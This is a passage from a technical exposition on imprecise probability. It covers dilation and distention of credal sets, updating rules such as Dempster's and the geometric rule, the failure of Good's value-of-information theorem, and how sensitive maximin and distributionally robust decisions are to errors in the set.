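Other sets never dilate any event, however wide they are. Suppose the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than *k* times as probable as another. The highest odds of *A* are then *k* times its odds under the uniform distribution, and this remains true after any observation. The uniform odds of *A* cannot rise after both *B* and not-*B*, so the highest odds cannot either. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove a converse for sets around the uniform distribution on an interval. If such a set treats regions of equal length alike and never dilates any event, it must be of this kind.

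Dilation also tends to be milder when the data favour some outcomes over others without ruling any out. Suppose a coin's bias lies in one of ten equal intervals, each with probability 0.1, and the agent knows nothing about where in an interval it lies. If the agent learns whether the second decimal digit of the bias is even, the probability of every interval then ranges from 0 to 1. If the agent sees one toss instead, only the two middle intervals dilate. The interval from 0.4 to 0.5 has probability 0.074 to 0.109 after heads and 0.093 to 0.130 after tails. With 100 intervals, still only two dilate, and they cover a tenth as much of the range of possible biases.

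### Dilation as data accumulate

In the 1990s, Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied the extent of dilation in robust Bayesian models. They warned in a 1997 passage, which Stewart and Nielsen quote, that what happens with unlimited data is not always a useful guide to the short run. In a common statistical model, some dilation can even worsen with more data.

An analyst takes *n* measurements of an unknown quantity θ, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96/√*n* on either side of the average. Let *A* be the event that this interval contains θ. Whatever θ is, *A* has probability 0.95, so every prior for θ gives *A* probability exactly 0.95 before the data arrive. The analyst's best-guess prior is a standard normal distribution, but a tenth of the prior probability may follow any distribution. The table shows the range of probabilities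 for *A* after updating on measurements that average 0. Other averages give wider ranges.

| Number of measurements | Probability that the interval contains θ |
|---|---|
| Before any data | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 to 0.996 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 to 0.9995 |

The lower bound falls because the free tenth of the probability can all be placed at a single point just outside the interval, where the likelihood is about 15 per cent of its maximum for every *n*. The best guess spreads its probability over the whole line, so its average likelihood, relative to the same maximum, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The single point therefore eventually holds most of the updated probability.

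The analyst still learns where θ is. A half-width of √(ln *n*/*n*) keeps the lower probability near 0.9, and any fixed larger multiple sends it to 1 as *n* grows. This half-width also shrinks to zero, but more slowly than 1.96/√*n*, and with a million measurements it is 3.7 standard errors. Restricting the set of priors helps more. If the analyst allows only priors whose density, relative to the best guess, varies by at most a factor of 2, the odds of *A* can change by at most that factor. The probability of *A* then settles at about 0.905 to 0.974. This is still dilation, since only the prior varies and the error distribution is fixed, but it does not get worse as *n* grows.

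### Why dilation is not a jump

In the matching example, every distribution gives heads probability 1/2, so conditioning is continuous in total variation and at most doubles the distance between two distributions. If the range for *G* were 0.11 to 0.9 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, one end of the updated range for *A* would move by 0.01.

The same sensitivity bound limits dilation when we apply it to two members of the same set. If no two members are more than *d* apart in total variation, then after observing *B* their probabilities for any event differ by at most *d* divided by the lower probability of *B*. Suppose *G* has probability 0.49 to 0.51. The members are at most 0.02 apart, so the range for *A* after the toss can be at most 0.04 wide. Its actual width is 0.02. As the set shrinks to a single distribution, the amount of dilation goes to zero, provided the observation's lower probability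 stays above some fixed positive number.

Even an observation with lower probability zero can dilate an event without causing a jump. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* analyses an example of Andrew Gelman's in which a boxer fights a wrestler and somebody tosses a fair coin. The agent has no opinion about who will win, or about how the fight and the coin are related. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Under regular extension, the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the opposite report would have had the same effect. But the updated set is vacuous on the outcomes that remain possible, and neither regular nor natural extension jumps at a set whose regular extension is vacuous.

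A discontinuity does appear if we measure closeness only by the probability of *A*. Compare the agent whose range for *G* is 0.1 to 0.9 with one who gives *G* probability exactly 0.5. Before the toss, both give *A* probability 0.5, so by this measure the distance between them is zero. After the toss, the first agent's range for *A* is 0.1 to 0.9, while the second still gives *A* probability 0.5. The same bounds for *A* can therefore lead to different bounds after the toss, so updating is not a well-defined operation on those bounds. If we instead compare the full sets of distributions over *G* and the coin, the agents are 0.4 apart in total variation both before and after the toss, and the discontinuity does not appear.

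To compare two models, an analyst should therefore look at their joint distributions for the question and the evidence. Whether the models agree on the answer before the evidence arrives does little to predict whether they will agree afterwards.

### Distention

Dilation concerns one event, but Stewart and Nielsen also ask whether the set as a whole spreads out. They define the set's diameter as the largest total variation distance between two of its members, and say that a partition *distends* the set if the diameter grows after every possible observation.

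Dilation does not imply distention. The matching example has four outcomes, and *A* consists of the first two.

| Distribution | Heads, *G* | Tails, not *G* | Tails, *G* | Heads, not *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| First, after heads | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second, after heads | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| First, after tails | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
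| Second, after tails | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The distance between the two distributions is 0.8 before the toss and remains 0.8 after either heads or tails. They differ on the probability of *G* before the toss and on the probability of *A* afterward.

Stewart and Nielsen's other example has distention without dilation. The agent learns whether the outcome is one of the first two or one of the last two.

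| Distribution | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P*, before | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 3/5 |
| *Q*, before | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| *P*, after "1 or 2" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| *Q*, after "1 or 2" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| *P*, after "3 or 4" | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| *Q*, after "3 or 4" | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The distance grows from 1/10 to 1/6 after "1 or 2" and to 3/28, or about 0.107, after "3 or 4", but no event dilates under this or any other partition. Stewart and Nielsen give a third example in which both dilation and distention occur, and they prove that making a set convex does not affect whether it distends.

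Distention is closer than dilation to the sensitivity that matters for stability. If two agents start with *P* and *Q*, every observation they could share magnifies the distance between their probabilities. The magnification is still finite, and the sensitivity bound limits it.

It also depends on which distance is used. Stewart and Nielsen note that the Kullback-Leibler divergence from *Q* to *P* does not grow across the partition in the second table. It never can for two fixed distributions, because the divergence over all outcomes equals the divergence over the observations plus the *P*-weighted average of the divergences that remain after each observation. At least one of the remaining divergences is therefore no larger than the original.

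Stewart and Nielsen developed distention partly to correct a common description of dilation as the opposite of the *merging of opinions*. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if one agent gives probability zero to every event that another does, the first agent is certain that their opinions will converge as they share more evidence. Their theorem measures agreement by total variation, which dilation need not change. Distention does move opinions apart in the short run, although it, like dilation, is compatible with eventual convergence.

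### Constriction and the choice of rule

Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, show that conditioning a credal set cannot produce what they call *constriction*, the opposite of dilation, in which a probability becomes more precise whatever is observed. To see why, take the member *P* of the set that gives an event *A* its lowest probability. P(*A*) is an average of the probabilities P(*A* | *B*) over the possible observations *B*, so at least one of these is no higher than P(*A*), and the lower bound cannot rise after every observation. By the same argument, the upper bound cannot fall after every observation.

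The argument works only if the set is closed. Caprio and Seidenfeld construct an experiment for an agent whose probability for *A* can be any number strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The experiment has infinitely many possible results, and each gives *A* a single probability within that range. Across all the results, these probabilities come arbitrarily close to 0.4 and 0.6.

Other updating rules can constrict the set, narrowing it whatever the observation, but the gain in precision is suspect. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* points out that if every result would exclude the same probabilities, the agent could have excluded them without running the experiment.

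In the model with a free tenth of the probability, the updating rule determines whether the range for *A* widens or narrows. Ordinary conditioning widens it from 0.45–0.55 to 0.409–0.591. Dempster's rule gives the same range, keeping only the distributions that made the observation most probable, which put the whole free tenth inside the observed event. The geometric rule keeps only those that made the observation least probable, which put the free tenth outside the event, so it gives *A* probability exactly 0.5. These results illustrate a theorem in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. For a two-cell partition and a wide class of models, if either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates an event, the other must constrict it.

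The matching coin lies outside that class because its lower probability is not 2-monotone. Every distribution in the example gives heads the same probability, so any rule that selects distributions by the probability they gave the observed toss keeps them all. Dempster's rule, the geometric rule and Cattaneo's alpha-cut rule all return 0.1 to 0.9. The repair for jumps at improbable observations does not prevent this dilation.

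A rule that avoids dilation may have a worse flaw. Three prisoners, Adam, Ben and Carl, know that one of them, chosen at random, will be paroled and the others will die. Adam asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die. If Adam is the one to be paroled, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. If δ is the probability that the guard names Ben in that case, Adam's chance of survival once the guard has named Ben is δ/(1 + δ).

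| How Adam updates | Chance of survival after "Ben" | Chance of survival after "Carl" |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes δ = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Conditions every distribution | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning widens Adam's original 1/3 into a range that is vague but contains the right answer for every value of δ. Dempster's rule raises his probability of living whatever the guard answers. It assumes that a guard who was free to choose was certain to give the answer Adam heard, which cannot be true of both answers. If Adam bets by this rule, he will pay 0.66 beforehand for a bet that returns 1 if he dies, and 0.49 after either answer for a bet that returns 1 if he lives, so he spends 1.15 and gets back 1. The geometric rule makes the opposite assumption and allows a similar sure loss.

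### Paying not to know

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for an agent who maximises expected utility under a single distribution. Whatever option looks best now will still be available after the observation, and sometimes the observation will reveal a better one. In symbols,

$$\sum_B P(B)\,\max_a E_P(a\mid B)\ \ge\ \max_a E_P(a),$$

where *a* ranges over the options and *B* over the possible observations.

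The theorem fails for an agent who conditions a credal set and uses the maximin rule. Suppose this agent can choose between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the coin matches *G*. Before the toss, the bet is worth 0.5, so the agent takes it. After the agent sees the coin, the bet's lower expectation is 0.1 whichever way the coin landed, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. An agent who foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to choose before seeing the coin. Stewart and Nielsen report that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld call such a payment "negative tuition".

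The proof fails because the agent finds the worst case separately after each observation. The worst distribution after heads is the one that gives *G* probability 0.1, and after tails it is the one that gives *G* probability 0.9. No member of the set is worst in both cases, and every member gives the bet an expectation of 0.5 over the whole experiment. The agent can avoid the cost by choosing a plan before the toss and keeping to it.

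### Is dilation a defect?

In 2010, the philosopher Roger White used the matching coin to argue against imprecise credences. Suppose you have no idea whether some proposition *p* is true, but a friend knows. The friend takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "*p*" and "not *p*" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, hiding the original markings. You see the coin land with "*p*" showing. It has now landed heads if and only if *p* is true, so heads and *p* must have the same probability. Either your credence in *p* has become a precise 1/2, or your credence in heads has become as imprecise as your credence in *p* was. White finds the first unacceptable because the toss does not seem to be evidence about *p*, and the second because you still know that the coin is fair. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, White would avoid the problem by using precise probabilities and Laplace's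 principle of indifference, which gives *p* probability 1/2 from the start.

James Joyce, a defender of imprecise credences, accepts that the probability of heads dilates. Seeing "*p*" ties heads to a proposition about which you know almost nothing, so the coin's fairness no longer determines the probability of heads. The statistician Constantinos Goutis explains dilation more generally in a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper. The agent's probability for *A* was precise, but the joint probability of *A* and the observation was not, so dilation reveals existing uncertainty and adds none.

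*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* makes this persuasive with the example of a clinical trial. Two patients will be randomly assigned, one to treatment I and the other to treatment II. By symmetry, each has probability 1/2 of improving more than the other. Once the doctors announce the assignment, that probability widens to the whole interval from 0 to 1, because nobody knows which treatment is better. Nobody knew beforehand either, but the random assignment made that ignorance irrelevant.

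Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most striking examples rely on an equivocation about independence. If every distribution in the set makes *A* independent of the observation, *A* cannot dilate. With sets, however, "independent" can also mean, more weakly, that learning *B* leaves the bounds for *A* unchanged. Suppose a set contains every joint distribution in which *B* has probability 1/2. Learning *B* leaves the range for *A* at 0 to 1, yet under some members *A* happens exactly when *B* does. In White's case, nearly every distribution in the set makes heads and the visible side dependent, although the visible side can seem irrelevant because it favours neither answer on balance. This reply explains why dilation looks paradoxical, but it does not restore Good's theorem.

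In 2014, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele examined whether dilation could be avoided by changing the updating rule or by permitting only credal sets that never dilate. Rules that select distributions by their predictive success don't prevent dilation in the matching coin example, because they keep the whole set. Permitting only credal sets that never dilate would, by Wasserman and Seidenfeld's theorem about coin tosses, rule out any imprecise probability strictly between 0 and 1.

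Wasserman and Seidenfeld differed about how serious dilation is. In their paper, Wasserman finds its consequences for betting unacceptable. They add that its seriousness depends on what the set represents. If the set is an incomplete description of one precise distribution, more careful questioning can shrink it, and the dilation will fade. If the agent's beliefs are indeterminate, there is nothing more to elicit, and the dilation stays. They also cite cases from practice, including an expert system for which Weichselberger and Pöhlmann recommended not collecting the information that caused dilation. But they knew of no measure of how often dilation affects the events that analysts care about.

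The problem also arises in the logic of belief change. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) tests a general form of conditioning against a standard list of postulates for rational revision. Two of the postulates fail because conditioning can lose precision even when the new information is consistent with everything the agent already accepted. The paper leaves open whether to give up those postulates or to reject conditioning as a reasonable method of revision.

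Stewart and Nielsen reply to the critics that precise probabilities have similar problems. Two Bayesians with a single distribution each can agree about *A* and then disagree after seeing the same coin, as the two members of the set do. Good's theorem can also fail for a single distribution if its probabilities add up over finitely many alternatives but not over infinitely many. Caprio and Seidenfeld give an example, due to Lester Dubins, in which *A* has probability 1/2 but learning the value of a certain whole number raises it to 1, whatever the number is. This answers the charge that only sets of probabilities can give someone a reason to avoid information. But ordinary precise models exclude Dubins's example by requiring countable additivity, whereas the matching coin needs only four outcomes.

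### A laboratory test

*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) tests whether people behave as if their probabilities dilate. Participants bet on a draw from an urn with known proportions, then received a message about the draw. Whether the message was truthful depended on a draw from a second urn, whose proportions they did not know.

This is another version of the matching coin example. If half the balls in the known urn are red, the probability of red is 1/2 before the message. After the message "red", it equals the probability that the message is truthful, which could be almost anything, and after "not red", it equals the probability that the message is false. An ambiguity-averse participant, who prefers known odds as in Ellsberg's puzzle, should therefore value the bet less after either message, while a participant who prefers unknown odds should value it more.

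Only the second prediction held. The ambiguity-seeking participants raised their valuations substantially, but the ambiguity-averse ones did not change theirs. Shishkin and Ortoleva also tested bets on urns with unknown proportions and found sizable reactions to the messages, so participants did not ignore this kind of information. The unchanged valuations are evidence that ambiguity-averse people do not condition every distribution and then apply maximin. They are compatible with several alternatives, such as keeping a valuation formed before the message, and they do not show which way of updating is rational.

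## When a small change in the set changes the decision

A small error in the credal set is less dangerous for an agent who makes a single decision with no further observations than for one who must update first. Under the maximin rule, the error can change which option the agent chooses, but the chosen option's minimum expected utility over the correct set will be at most slightly below that of the best option.

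Let *C* be the right credal set and *C'* the slightly different one that the agent uses, at Hausdorff distance *d* in total variation. The *range* of a payoff *X* is its highest value minus its lowest. For a payoff between 0 and 1, the lower expectations over the two sets differ by at most *d*, as Cattaneo's theorem on distances implies. Rescaling the payoff gives

$$|\underline{E}_C(X)-\underline{E}_{C'}(X)|\le \mathrm{range}(X)\cdot d.$$

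If the payoff changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between outcomes, *L* times the Wasserstein-1 Hausdorff distance is also a bound.

Now let the agent choose among several options. Write *R* for the largest range among their payoffs and *e* for *Rd*, so that no option's lower expectation moves by more than *e*. Suppose option *a* is best under *C*, and its decision margin, the gap to the next best option, is *m*. Under *C'* its lead is still at least *m* − 2*e*, so the choice can change only if *m* is at most 2*e*. If the agent does choose a different option *a'*, then

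$$\underline{E}_C(a')\ \ge\ \underline{E}_{C'}(a')-e\ \ge\ \underline{E}_{C'}(a)-e\ \ge\ \underline{E}_C(a)-2e.$$

The middle inequality holds because *a'* is best under *C'*, and the other two follow from applying the bound to each option. Acting on the wrong set therefore lowers the agent's guaranteed expectation by at most 2*e*.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose *C* contains a single distribution, which gives rain probability 0.505. A bet that pays 1 on rain has an expected value 0.01 higher than a bet that pays 1 on no rain. Moving 0.005 of probability from rain to no rain makes the two bets equal, so a change of *e* = 0.005 can close a gap of 2*e* = 0.01. If one of two options is a sure payment, its value is fixed, so *e* replaces 2*e* in both results.

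*Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* describes an early version of the margin for a single distribution and gives an algorithm for finding the smallest change in the probabilities that makes a different option best.

### A change of choice that costs little

An agent can take a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The right credal set gives rain a probability between 0.401 and 0.9, but the agent uses 0.399 to 0.9. An agent following maximin would take the bet under the right set, but takes the sure payment under its own. This lowers its guaranteed expectation from 0.401 to 0.4, a loss of 0.001. The sets are 0.002 apart, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.002.

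The loss is small only in lower expectation. If the probability of rain is really 0.9, the agent has given up a bet worth 0.9 for a payment of 0.4. That difference does not affect a maximin choice. Someone who minds it has reason to reconsider maximin, since more accurate bounds would not help.

The theorem applies to whichever set the agent holds when choosing. In Cattaneo's example, where *X* is 1, 2 or 3, the two sets are 0.01 apart before the observation and 0.505 apart after it. The range of *X* is 2, so its lower expectations under the two sets can differ by at most 0.02 before the observation and 1.01 after it, and they do differ by these amounts. The jump comes entirely from the update, not from the decision rule.

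### Ties and randomised options

The value of the best option changes continuously, but the choice switches abruptly where two options tie. Here, that happens when the lower probability of rain passes 0.4.

No sensible rule for choosing among finitely many options avoids such jumps, because a rule that never jumps must pick the same option for every credal set. An agent can turn any credal set gradually into any other by averaging their members and shifting the weight from the first set to the second. A rule that never jumps would pick the same option throughout this change, and therefore for both sets.

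Randomising lets the agent change its decision gradually. Suppose the agent takes the bet with probability *t* and the sure payment otherwise. If rain has lower probability *l*, this mixture has lower expectation 0.4 + *t*(*l* − 0.4). The best *t* still jumps from 0 to 1 as *l* passes 0.4. But an agent who will accept a small loss in lower expectation can raise *t* linearly from 0 at *l* = 0.39 to 1 at *l* = 0.41. The loss is then at most 0.00125, and an error of 0.001 in *l* changes *t* by only 0.05. Raising *t* over a narrower range of *l* reduces the maximum loss but makes *t* more sensitive to errors in *l*.

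Randomising can also be a hedge. Suppose rain has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent can choose a bet that pays 1 if it rains or a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. The lower expectations of the two bets are 0.3 and 0.4. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expectation of 0.5 under every distribution, which is higher than either lower expectation. This choice is stable because the fair coin remains best as long as the interval extends to both sides of 1/2. If the lower bound rises past 1/2, the best choice jumps to always betting on rain. The hedge works only if the agent evaluates the worst case before the coin is tossed. An agent who evaluates it separately for each result of the toss values the mixture at 0.35, the average of 0.3 and 0.4.

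### Other decision rules

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest. An option's regret under a distribution is how far its expectation falls below that of the best option. If rain has probability 0.3 to 0.6, the sure payment of 0.4 has a regret of up to 0.2 and the bet on rain has a regret of up to 0.1, so minimax regret selects the bet, whereas maximin selects the sure payment. The choice changes when the midpoint of the interval crosses 0.4, so an error at either end can change it.

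Other rules can permit several options. An option is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expectation under at least one member of the set. It is *maximal* if no other single option has a higher expectation under every member. Every E-admissible option is maximal, but when there are three or more options, a maximal option may not be E-admissible. For example, if the probability of rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the options might be a sure 0.45, a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. The sure 0.45 is maximal because each bet is worth only 0.4 under some distribution in the set, but it is not E-admissible because at least one bet is worth 0.5 or more under every distribution.

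E-admissibility and maximality can both exclude an option after a tiny change in the set. Suppose an agent may stake 1 on an event at even odds or decline. The bet's expectation is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the event's probability. If *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the bet is E-admissible and maximal, because it ties with declining at *p* = 0.5. If the upper bound drops by 0.001 to 0.499, the bet loses at least 0.002 on average under every distribution, and both rules exclude it. Under maximin or minimax regret, the agent declines in both cases.

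An agent who wrongly uses the wider interval may therefore accept a bet that has an expected loss under every member of the correct set, including a loss of 0.2 under one of them. For these rules, no bound proportional to *d* limits the loss in lower expectation. But the bet must be nearly optimal under some member of the correct set, and here it is only 0.002 worse than the best option when *p* = 0.499. As the sets converge, an option that remains admissible throughout is also admissible at the limit, though an excluded option can become admissible there too.

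Where the jump occurs depends on a convention. If the agent also excludes an option whenever another does at least as well under every probability in the set and better under some, the bet is excluded at 0.4 to 0.5 too. It becomes admissible once the upper bound exceeds 0.5.

An analyst can avoid relying on a yes-or-no verdict by reporting the continuous quantity that determines it. For E-admissibility, this is the option's smallest regret over the set, which rises from 0 to 0.002 in the example.

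| Rule | Quantity that decides the choice | Most it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Gap in lower expectation between two options | 2*Rd* |
| Minimax regret | Gap in largest regret between two options | 4*Rd* |
| E-admissibility | The option's smallest regret over the set | 2*Rd* |
| Maximality | The largest gain that switching to one other option guarantees | 2*Rd* |

The figure for regret is twice the one for maximin because the difference between two payoffs can have a range of up to 2*R*.

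### Balls around a best guess

Operations researchers study the same problem under the name *distributionally robust optimisation*, usually in terms of costs. They choose the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over a set of distributions. The set is often a ball, which contains every distribution within some radius of a central one, such as the distribution of the recorded data. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) notes that when the data are a random sample, Wasserstein balls around the data's distribution can serve as confidence sets for the true distribution.

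If two balls have centres δ apart and radii *r* and *s*, their Hausdorff distance is at most δ + |*r* − *s*|. To prove this, we take any *Q* in the ball of radius *r*. *Q* is at most *r* + δ from the other ball's centre ν. If *r* + δ is more than *s*, we mix *Q* with ν, giving *Q* weight *s*/(*r* + δ). This multiplies the distance to ν by the same factor, so the mixture lies in the other ball, and it is at most *r* + δ − *s* from *Q*. The argument works for total variation, Wasserstein-1 and every other integral probability metric.

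Together with the bound on expectations, this shows that if the cost of every decision changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the best worst-case cost changes by at most *L*(δ + |*r* − *s*|). *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves this result. It also proves that if the true distribution lies within *r* of the centre and the agent uses a ball of radius *r*, the true expected cost of the agent's decision is at most 2*Lr* above the lowest possible.

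Suppose a shop must order stock before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 4, so *L* is 4. If the shop's forecast is within half a unit of the true distribution in Wasserstein-1 distance, an order chosen using that radius costs at most 4 more than one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

The order may not depend on the radius at all. If demand can be any number, a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius *r* adds exactly 4*r* to the worst-case cost of every order, so the best order stays the same. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* reports 25,000 simulated cases in which three ways of setting the radius around the same forecast gave average radii between about 10 and 27, but the average excess cost was 1.22 for all three. The decision is stable only because the shop would have placed the same order with a radius of 0, so the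 ball gives it no protection.

A larger radius does change decisions in other models. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) studies a factory that makes two products. As the radius grows, the best plan is to produce more when stocks are near balance, but to produce at full capacity in fewer cases of deep backlog.

The theory covers systems that a controller steers continuously while an adversary picks a new distribution of disturbances from the ball at every moment. The value again changes by at most a constant times the sum of the change in radius and the distance between centres. This bound requires, among other conditions, that the discount rate exceed the fastest rate at which two nearby states can drift apart. If a difference can grow by 5 per cent a year and the discount rate is 8 per cent, its discounted size shrinks by about 3 per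 cent a year and its total over time stays finite. If the discount rate were 3 per cent, the total might be infinite.

Gim and colleagues also warn against relying on weak convergence when outcomes are unbounded. If we start with the distribution at the centre of a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius *r* and move a probability of 1/*n* a distance of *nr*, the new distribution is still in the ball. As *n* grows, the new distribution converges weakly to the centre, but the expectation of a cost proportional to distance stays *r* away from its value at the centre.

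### Sets defined by averages

An analyst may know only some averages, such as a mean and a variance, and so use every distribution that agrees with them. *Quantitative Stability Analysis for Distributionally Robust Optimization With Moment Constraints* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2015) shows that such a set is stable if some distribution still agrees with the averages after any sufficiently small change in their values. This is a Slater-type condition like the one for intersections.

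Under this condition, if a distribution violates the requirements by a small amount, its total variation distance from the set is at most a constant times that amount. The set and the best worst-case cost then move by at most a constant times the change in the parameters raised to a power, which depends on how smoothly the requirements vary with the parameters. Zhang and colleagues also let the set depend on the decision, as when the design of a structure affects its chance of failure.

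A measuring instrument shows why the condition matters. Suppose its error lies between −1 and 1, with mean 0 and variance at most *v*. The condition fails at *v* = 0 because no distribution has a variance below 0. If the loss equals the size of the error, the worst expected loss is √*v*. Raising *v* from 0 to 0.0001 then raises the worst expected loss from 0 to 0.01, whereas the same increase at *v* = 0.25 raises it by only about 0.0001. If the loss is instead 1 for any nonzero error and 0 otherwise, the worst expected loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as *v* is positive.

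If the worst-case loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a small change in the set can move the best decision a long way while barely changing the minimum loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the objective, in an equivalent form with extra variables, rises at least in proportion to the distance from its best solutions. Every best solution for a slightly different set is then close to one of the original best solutions. Some of the original solutions may still disappear, as one of two tied options does when a small change breaks the tie.

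### Contaminated data

More data usually bring the centre of a ball closer to the true distribution, but not if the measurements are systematically wrong. Xu and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Statistical Robustness in Distributionally Robust Optimization Models*, compare the cost estimate from contaminated data with the estimate from clean data. They assume that altering the data changes the estimate by at most *L* times the average alteration. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the probability distributions of the two estimates is then at most *L* times the distance between the distributions that generate the contaminated and clean data.

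A ball centred on the recorded data satisfies this assumption when costs change by at most *L* per unit, because altering the data moves its centre no farther than the average alteration. Suppose a meter reads every leak 0.02 litres too high, and the cost changes by at most 3 dollars per litre. The estimates are then within 0.06 dollars of each other in this sense, however many readings the engineer takes.

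It gives little protection against gross errors. If one reading in a thousand is 10,000 litres too high, the average alteration is 10 litres, the same as if every reading were 10 litres too high. For sets defined by a sample mean and covariance, Xu and Zhang also need a Slater condition.

### The shape of the set

All these bounds compare sets of the same kind, but choosing a different kind of set can reverse a decision even when both sets are small. *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) defines an option's *worst-case sensitivity* as how fast its worst expected cost rises as a set begins to grow around a single distribution. This sensitivity is the range of the cost for a total variation ball, and its standard deviation for balls based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence and other smooth divergences.

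Suppose option A costs 0.99 with probability 0.999 and 10.99 otherwise, while option B costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an expected cost of 1. A has the larger range, 10 against 2, but the smaller standard deviation, 0.32 against 1.

| Set around the best guess | Worst expected cost of A | Worst expected cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of at most 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 0.00005 | 1.003 | 1.010 |

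An agent who uses the total variation ball chooses B, and one who uses the divergence ball chooses A. The rare cost of 10.99 can become eleven times as probable within the total variation ball, but its probability can rise by only about a third within the divergence ball. Which ball is right depends on how well the analyst knows the probability of the rare event.

Gotoh and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set can make a decision more sensitive to errors than ignoring uncertainty about the model would. They suggest choosing the kind of set according to which errors could harm the decision most. They choose its size by plotting expected cost against sensitivity, because they see no reason why a conventional 95 per cent confidence level should give good results.

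### Stable decision problems

Bayesian statisticians asked similar questions about single distributions decades earlier. *Stable Decision Problems* (Kadane and Chuang, 1976) starts from the observation that people state their opinions and losses only approximately. It considers two sequences of distributions that both converge weakly to the same opinion. The agent makes a nearly optimal decision for a distribution from one sequence, but the correct distribution is the corresponding one from the other. A loss function and an opinion are *strongly stable* together if the extra expected loss always goes to 0 as the distributions converge and the decision approaches the optimum. They are *weakly stable* if this holds only for some suitable choice among the nearly optimal decisions, and *unstable* otherwise. Errors in the loss function don't affect this classification if they vanish uniformly.

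In one of their examples, an engineer should replace a pipe if it leaks more than 1 litre an hour and keep it otherwise, and either mistake has a loss of 1. The engineer gives probability 0.3 to a leak below 1 litre, 0.4 to exactly 1 and 0.3 to more than 1, so keeping the pipe has an expected loss of 0.3. But if the leaks of 1 litre are really 1 + 1/*n*, keeping the pipe has an expected loss of 0.7, which is 0.4 more than replacing it, however large *n* is. The margin theorem does not exclude this, because the distributions are 0.4 apart in total variation and the loss changes too abruptly for the Wasserstein version to apply. When both mistakes have the same loss, the problem is unstable exactly when the probability of a leak below the threshold is less than 1/2 and the probability of a leak at or below it is more than 1/2.

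Squared error is unstable for a different reason. If an agent estimates a quantity and loses the square of the error, the best estimate is the mean. Moving a probability of 1/*n* to the value *n* shifts the mean by about 1, so the old estimate has an extra expected loss of about 1 for every large *n*. The total variation distance between the old and new opinions is at most 1/*n*, but the margin theorem gives no bound because the loss has no upper limit. Kadane and Chuang show that this happens for any opinion with finite variance when the quantity can be any real number.

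This conclusion depends on measuring the extra loss in absolute terms. If the original opinion is a standard normal distribution and *n* is 1,000, even the best estimate has an expected loss of about 1,000 under the altered distribution. Using the old estimate instead raises that loss by only about 0.1 per cent.

Kadane and Chuang also prove that a bounded loss is strongly stable with any opinion if it varies continuously with the unknown quantity, uniformly over decisions. Squared error meets this condition when the quantity and the estimates lie in a bounded interval. On the whole real line, squared error meets it if the loss is capped. With a cap of 100, a far-off value with probability 1/*n* can add at most 100/*n* to the expected loss of any estimate. But the agent then treats an error of 1,000 as no worse than an error of 10.

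## Planning before the observation and deciding in stages

A maximin agent that knows which observations are possible can avoid the instability of updating by choosing a *plan* before the observation. The plan fixes an option for each possible observation, and the agent carries it out afterward.

A plan has a definite payoff for every outcome, so the agent can evaluate it with the credal set it already holds. If the plan selects option $a_B$ after observation *B*, its lower expectation is

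$$\min_{P\in C}\ \sum_B E_P(a_B\,1_B),$$

where $1_B$ is 1 if *B* happens and 0 otherwise. An agent who conditions first would instead minimise $E_P(a_B 1_B)/P(B)$ separately for each observation. The formula for a plan contains no division by P(*B*), so an improbable observation cannot magnify an error, and the margin theorem for single decisions applies to plans without change.

### The three-value example decided in advance

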